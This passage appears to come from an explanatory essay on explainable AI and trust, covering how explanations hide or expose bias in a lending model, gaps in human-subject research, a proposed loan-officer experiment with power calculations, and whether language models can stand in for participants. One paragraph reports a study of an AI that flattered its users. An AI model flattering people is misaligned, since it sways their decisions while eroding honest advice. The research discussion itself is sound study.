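Whether the officer objects probably depends on what she already believed. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes that people make sense of an AI by projecting their own beliefs onto it, as they do with other people. It also found that participants expected the AI to be right most of the time. An explanation that fits the officer's own reasoning therefore gives her little reason to look further.

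In an experiment in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022), people who held the intuitions that the researchers expected agreed with the AI 90.71 per cent of the time when its explanation matched those intuitions and 25 per cent of the time when it conflicted with them. People also agreed with the AI more often when the researchers anonymised the information so that they couldn't draw on what they knew. Agreement was 70.64 per cent in that version, compared with 54.32 per cent in the ordinary one.

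*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes how an explanation that doesn't reflect the AI's actual reasoning could harm a patient. A doctor may follow bad treatment advice because the explanation doesn't conflict with the doctor's own ideas, even though the AI's reasoning does.

An explanation is therefore most likely to expose a bias when the bias is visible on the screen and the reader doesn't share it. Kaufman and colleagues' experiments met both conditions, because the charts listed sex as a factor and many people think lenders shouldn't use it. An explanation is likely to hide a bias when the cause arises earlier, in the data, as when branches record late payments differently, or when the explainer omits the factor responsible. It can also make a bias seem reasonable to someone who already partly shares it.

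The bank could improve its chances of finding unfairness by choosing readers whom the model treats badly, since they have more reason to look for it than people the model favours. But their suspicions aren't proof. All 19 non-binary participants in Kaufman and colleagues' experiments considered the model discriminatory, whether they saw the unfair one or the fairer one. The researchers suggest that data with only two genders may have made these participants feel excluded, which is a fair complaint but a different one from a complaint about unequal lending rates.

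Comparisons would help more than single explanations, because a small penalty for postcode on one chart is easier to excuse than different answers for two applicants who differ only in postcode. The bank should also count how often the AI recommends loans for each group. In Kaufman and colleagues' model, the figures of 24 per cent for men and 1.4 per cent for women were a clear warning before anyone looked at a chart. Explanations could then help people see how much of that gap came from sex itself and how much from other inputs, such as occupation and working hours.

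## What has not been tested, and how to test a model of trust

Most of the experiments described so far changed one thing, such as a chart or a citation, and measured one or two results. They tested single links in the chain from data to user, but not whether trust and bias pass along the whole chain as the dependency model predicts. Researchers have hardly studied some of the links.

### Counting what researchers measured

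Sperrle and colleagues reviewed work from 2015 to 2019 and found 21 experiments that compared different versions of an AI system or its explanations. Fifteen of them measured how much people trusted the model. Seventeen gave people explanations, but only three of those measured trust in the explanation, and only two varied how faithful it was. If trust in the model fell in one of the other experiments, researchers could not tell whether people doubted the explanation or believed it and disliked what it revealed about the model.

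Researchers who built new systems tested their explanations even less. Sperrle and colleagues examined 35 such papers. Only one compared people who had explanations with people who didn't, and only one discussed how faithful the explanations were. The gaps may be wider than this, because Sperrle and colleagues left out papers that covered few of the features they were looking for.

Many papers on explanation include no test with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers in a large database, then picked out 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". They read those 253 and found that 128 had tested an explanation with people, or 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254.

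That figure is almost certainly too low. The search looked for words like "user" next to words like "test" or "interview", but not for "study", so it could miss an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Nauta and colleagues, who read the papers they counted, found user studies in about one in five. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise their figure only to 7 per cent. The two counts cover different kinds of paper, and the share for the whole field probably lies between them.

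Some of the 128 tests were also poor. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Others asked people whether an explanation was explainable, or compared the explanation with an alternative that contained grammatical errors.

The most useful recent count is *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026), which covers only experiments with users. It reviewed 107 papers, most from 20 leading journals and conferences, and recorded what each one studied.

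| What the experiments studied | Papers out of 107 |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI system | 51 |
| How often people accept its advice | 37 |
| How well people perform the task | 35 |
| How good people think the explanation is | 28 |
| The user's expertise in the subject | 19 |
| Whether people understand the explanation | 10 |
| Whether people recognise wrong advice | 7 |
| How much the decision matters | 2 |

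Only seven papers appear in the row for recognising wrong advice, although appropriate reliance means rejecting wrong advice as well as accepting right advice. The number may be a little higher, because some of the 37 papers on accepting advice separated right advice from wrong. The review has no category for trust in the explanation itself. It counts papers that measured whether people found an explanation satisfying or persuasive, which is similar, but a loan officer could find a chart persuasive and still suspect that it misrepresents the model.

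### Which gaps have narrowed

Researchers have made progress on faithfulness. In several experiments since 2020, they have deliberately made explanations less accurate before showing them to people. One of these experiments had 200 participants and used several degrees of correctness. Researchers also observe behaviour more often, instead of relying only on questionnaires.

Studies with professionals are also more common, at least in medicine, but most have very few participants, and most reliance experiments still use novices. Studies of high-stakes decisions are still rare. Sperrle and colleagues noticed that many of the early experiments concerned recommendations or social media feeds, where a mistake does the user almost no harm. The two papers in the last row of the table suggest that this has not changed much.

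The largest gap is the role of providers. The 2026 review has no category for who built the model or the explainer, so it can't show whether anyone has tested this. It reports that few researchers ran experiments in real workplaces or used working AI systems. Most used mock-ups, which let them control how often the AI is right. Reinhard and colleagues also found no attempt to track how the results of using an AI change people's attitudes to it in the long term.

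Few researchers repeat each other's experiments. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports that Nava Tintarev made this point at a 2025 seminar on evaluating explanations. Another speaker, Timo Speith, had found nearly 250 proposed properties of explanations in 160 publications. When researchers measure so many different things, it is hard to tell whether a second experiment has confirmed the first. Speith suggested stating whether people are supposed to understand the explanation, the output or the model. Researchers could also state which of these they are measuring trust in.

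### Three predictions that could fail

As drawn, the dependency model of trust is hard to test because few results would count against it. Bias can enter at any block, and a user's prejudices can raise or lower trust, so the model's defenders could explain almost any result afterwards. But Sperrle and colleagues also make more definite claims, which can be turned into predictions.

One prediction is that a change in the AI's accuracy will affect the officer's trust in its recommendations before it affects her trust in the vendor, because in their account trust starts with the outputs and extends to the provider last.

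Another untested prediction is that doubt can spread from an explanation to the explainer and the model, if trust does. Suppose a bar chart indicates that a short time in his job counted against an applicant, but his file shows that he has been there for six years. The officer should then lose some trust in the model as well as in the chart, even if the recommendations are as accurate as before.

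The last untested claim is that naming a provider changes trust when everything else stays the same. Sperrle and colleagues assume this when they warn researchers not to tell participants who made a model unless the study can measure the effect of knowing.

### What names and labels have changed so far

*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* comes close to testing the claim about names. This 2025 study varied the source of health information and, separately, the source given on its label. People trusted the language model's text more than the human text (average scores of 3.85 and 3.62), but they trusted text labeled as human more than text labeled as AI (3.80 and 3.67). The label's effect was about the same whoever had written the text.

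*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found larger differences when people judged comments, some of which contained faulty reasoning. Among the 415 people who remembered the label correctly, average trust was 3.69 for comments with a human label, 2.88 for those with an AI label and 2.71 for those with no label. The labels did not significantly affect people's confidence in their judgements.

Both experiments compared people with machines, which differ more than two software companies do. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) used two invented AIs, one with an American-sounding name (DiscoveryAI) and one with a Chinese-sounding name (ZhengheAI). Their perceived origin made no difference to how persuasive they were. This counts against a strong version of the prediction, in which a provider's name changes what people do as well as how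 they feel.

How much people trust an AI can be a poor guide to how much they follow its advice. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted an AI fact-checker more also followed it more, but the correlation was only 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in reliance. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on an AI that flattered its users. Labels that disclosed the flattery or its effects slightly lowered trust but had little effect on how far the AI's advice swayed people.

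Jonaityte (2026) ran the test most like our bank's situation, giving 403 people standardised digital advice on an investment portfolio. Jonaityte randomly assigned each person either a bank or an independent firm as the adviser, then measured how far their choices departed from the recommendation, so the experiment can detect a change in behaviour as well as in opinion. It did not vary how accurate the advice was or how faithfully it was explained, so it can't show whether a good reputation makes people overlook a bad explanation.

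The claim about order has weaker support. In *From resistance to reliance*, an interview study, 16 of 18 radiologists said that the institution behind an AI affected their trust, and they preferred universities and hospitals to private companies. Two of the 18 added that a good reputation might persuade them to try a system, but its performance would decide whether they kept it. Prisse studied trust in AI companies with a vignette experiment, in which people judge short invented descriptions, and found that clear explanations and public accountability affected trust more than technical performance did. Participants assumed that the technology worked well enough for their needs.

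All this suggests that trust often begins with the provider. But the radiologists described their own habits and Prisse's participants read about companies, so neither study tracked anyone's trust as they used an AI.

### Why one questionnaire cannot show the order

*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) tested a longer chain with a survey of 342 AI users in South Korea. In its model, clear explanations help people understand an AI, understanding leads to trust, trust leads to calibration, and calibration leads to reliance. All the links were statistically significant. Perceived accuracy was more strongly linked to trust than understanding was, which fits the sceptics' view that results matter more than reasons.

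The survey can't show that the steps happen in this order. The correlation between trust and calibration was 0.631, and between calibration and reliance it was 0.600. If trust affects reliance only through calibration, the correlation between trust and reliance should be about

0.631 × 0.600 = 0.38

The actual figure was 0.42, which fits both the proposed order and its reverse equally well. In the reverse order, people who use an AI every day might come to believe that they have judged it well, and trust it for that reason. This chain also predicts a correlation of 0.38 (0.600 × 0.631).

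Rehman says the survey can't establish causes or their order. It also measured calibration only by asking people to rate statements about whether their trust matched the AI's performance. An officer who trusts her AI far too much would probably agree that her trust matched its performance. Participants chose which AI to rate, and Rehman didn't record their choices, so nobody can compare their trust with how well those AIs perform.

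Asking people to remember an earlier stage doesn't solve the problem. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) surveyed people in China who use DeepSeek and ChatGPT, and asked whether they had trusted DeepSeek's reliability before they started using it. Someone who has since had good experiences with DeepSeek may well remember trusting it from the beginning, even if they didn't.

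To learn the order, researchers need to measure trust several times. They also need to change something themselves, because repeated questionnaires alone can't rule out an outside cause, such as a news story that affects opinions of a company and its products at different speeds.

### An experiment that varies three things

The experiment below would test all three predictions. It uses old loans with known outcomes and a scorecard simple enough for the researchers to see exactly why it recommended each refusal. For each row, the researchers randomly assign each participant one version, independently of the other rows.

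| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The scorecard is right about 16 of 20 files, or 12 of 20 |
| Explanation | A faithful chart, an unfaithful chart or a placebo |
| Named provider | A long-established credit company, or a new start-up |

This makes 12 groups. The researchers would vary accuracy by choosing different files, not by changing the scorecard, so that a faithful chart means the same thing in every group. Accuracy shouldn't be much higher than 80 per cent. Palod and colleagues point out that if an AI is nearly always right, people who accept everything will do well and every explanation will seem to work.

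Four of the files with wrong recommendations would be the same for every participant, and the main analysis would use only those four. Each would contain a fact that the scorecard ignores. For example, the file might show that the applicant has paid off a debt that the scorecard still counts. A faithful chart would have a long bar for that debt, which could help a careful reader find the mistake. The unfaithful chart would have bars of the same lengths but attach them to the wrong facts. A separate group of people should rate both kinds of chart for plausibility beforehand, because otherwise the experiment might compare plausible charts with implausible ones.

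The placebo would be a panel of the same size with a sentence such as "This score reflects the details of the application." The design has no group without explanations because many earlier experiments have made that comparison, and another group would make this experiment larger.

Participants would come back once a week for four weeks and judge 20 new files each time. For each file, they would decide alone, see the recommendation and the explanation, and then decide again. They would earn 50 cents for each correct final decision, the larger of the two bonuses that Vasconcelos and colleagues used in their maze experiment. At the end of each session, they would learn which borrowers had repaid, so they could find out how good the scorecard is.

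They would also rate four things separately after each session: the recommendations, the explanations, the scorecard as a whole and the company. These ratings may be hard to separate. In the experiment with DiscoveryAI and ZhengheAI, answers about benevolence and integrity, two of the three qualities in the trust questionnaire, had a correlation of 0.97 after allowing for measurement error. If people's trust in the recommendations and their trust in the company are that closely related, no analysis can show which came first. The researchers should check this in a small pilot before paying for the full experiment.

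The fourth week would test whether obvious mistakes in the charts make people doubt the recommendations. Half the people with charts would see two such mistakes, such as a bar indicating a short time in the job when the file shows six years. The recommendations would be as accurate as in earlier weeks. This test would come last so that the mistakes could not affect the main results, which would come from the third week.

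Before collecting data, the researchers should publish their plan, including the main outcome, the rules for excluding people and the results that would count against each prediction.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Trust in outputs comes before trust in the provider | The scorecard's accuracy changes trust in the company at least as early as it changes trust in the recommendations |
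| Doubt about the explainer spreads to the model | Trust in the charts falls after the planted mistakes, but trust in the scorecard stays the same |
| Naming a provider changes trust | People trust the scorecard almost equally under both names |

"Almost equally" should be defined as a number. The researchers in the warning-label experiment, for example, decided in advance that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest difference they would care about. A published plan should also correct for testing several predictions at once, as Jonaityte's did, because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. The main analysis should include everyone, even participants who forget the company's name. They may differ from those who remember it, so excluding them could make the name's effect look larger or smaller than it is.

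The design could also include an AI that gets worse. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* proposes comparing a stable AI with one that degrades slowly and one that degrades quickly, while telling people different amounts about each AI's history. If trust starts with outputs, people should lose trust in a failing AI's recommendations before they lose trust in its maker.

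### How many people it would need

The main outcome is the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. Suppose they accept 53 per cent with the placebo and 47 per cent with the faithful chart. A bank using the faithful chart would then make 60 fewer mistakes for every 1,000 wrong recommendations, so the difference is worth detecting.

By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference that isn't there and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.8416 in the standard formula. The 0.5 is the average of the two acceptance rates.

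judgements per condition = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.8416 × √(0.53 × 0.47 + 0.47 × 0.53))² ÷ (0.53 − 0.47)²

The top of the fraction comes to 3.92 and the bottom is 0.0036, so the answer is about 1,089 judgements in each condition.

The formula assumes that every judgement is independent. If one person judges four files, her answers will resemble each other, because some people are more inclined to accept advice than others. With a correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers, the researchers must multiply the total by

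1 + (4 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.3

They then need about 1,416 judgements, or 354 people judging four wrong recommendations each.

The correlation of 0.1 is a guess. If it were 0.3, each condition would need 518 people, so the pilot should estimate it. Palod and colleagues had 25 people per group, each judging four wrong answers. At a correlation of 0.1, groups of that size have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 22 percentage points or more. The differences they found in how often people accepted wrong answers were much smaller.

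Giving each person more files reduces the number of people the experiment needs, but only up to a point. If each person saw eight wrong recommendations, 232 people per condition would be enough. Even with an unlimited number of files, the experiment would still need about 109 per condition, because more files reveal more about the same people's habits without adding new people.

With three kinds of explanation, the experiment needs about 1,062 people, or 1,068 if the 12 groups are the same size. If a fifth of the recruits drop out before the third week, the researchers should recruit 1,335. Someone who got every decision right in all four weeks would earn a $40 bonus, so bonuses for 1,068 people would total at most about $43,000.

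The comparison between the two company names would have 534 people on each side, enough to estimate the difference in acceptance of wrong recommendations to within about 3.4 percentage points and the difference in trust ratings to within about 0.12 standard deviations. A result close to zero would therefore suggest that any effect of the name is small, rather than that the experiment was too small to detect it.

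The sample would be too small for some other questions, such as whether a famous name makes people less sensitive to an unfaithful chart. To detect a 6-point difference between the chart's effect under one name and its effect under the other, the researchers would need 708 people in each of four groups, or 2,832 in total. That is four times the total of 708 needed for a simple comparison between two conditions. The plan should label any such result exploratory unless the researchers can recruit the larger sample.

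Few banks could supply 1,068 loan officers. A reasonable compromise is to run the full experiment with members of the public, then repeat the most important comparison with officers. This would take fewer officers if each one saw both kinds of chart, because her general willingness to accept advice would affect both sets of answers. However, seeing a bad chart first may make her suspicious of a good one later.

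### Can language models take the participants' place?

Recruiting this many people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried using language models to simulate participants. Simulations would cost very little, and researchers could test every version of an explanation before showing any to a person.

*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared this approach with Rel-A.I., an experiment in which people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose either to use the answer or to look it up themselves. The questions covered five subjects, such as law and philosophy, and the answers began with strong, moderate or weak expressions of certainty. This gave 15 acceptance rates to try to reproduce with language models.

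Some models hardly varied their behaviour. The smallest always looked the answer up. Another, Phi-3.5-mini, accepted 83.3 per cent of weakly worded answers about college mathematics, while people accepted 14.6 per cent.

When Wang and Hu used a more careful method, which measured how likely a model was to choose each option and reversed the order of the options, the best model's acceptance rates were still wrong by an average of 22.5 percentage points. This would matter less if the model had predicted the differences between subjects well, since experiments are usually about differences, but its errors there averaged 8.3 points. That is worse than the 4.6-point error from assuming that the subject makes no difference. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with new people would give an average discrepancy of 3.5 points.

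A model can also rank the conditions roughly correctly but be far off on the size of the differences between them. The rates from one 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the human rates, but its errors on the differences between subjects averaged 19.6 points. Errors that large would obscure the 6-point difference that the loan experiment is meant to detect.

The models in this test were small or fairly old, and none was close to the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models may do better. Wang and Hu also cite research in which models given interviews with real people reproduced some of those people's survey answers and experimental results. They cite other work in which simulated surveys exaggerated the differences between groups.

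*Label Over Logic?* found that source labels bias people's judgements of faulty reasoning more than they bias language models' judgements. If the same is true of company names, an experiment on providers that uses simulated loan officers would understate the importance of a provider's reputation. The bank would then wrongly conclude that it is safe to put a well-known provider's name on a poor explanation.

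Simulated participants also have nothing to lose, and Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust requires something to be at stake. A model can write that it is worried about a bad loan, but it has no bonus to lose if the loan isn't repaid.

Language models are still useful before the experiment begins. They can find confusing instructions, check that the analysis works on made-up data, and catch a placebo explanation that accidentally includes a real reason. They should replace people only in tasks where someone has already shown that the models reproduce the human results, including the size of the differences.

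That kind of check needs more detailed records than most researchers publish. Rel-A.I. released the average rates but not each person's choices, so Wang and Hu had to guess how much the human results would vary if someone repeated the experiment. Anyone who runs the loan experiment should publish every decision, with names removed, so others can check which simulated participants, if any, behave like the real ones.
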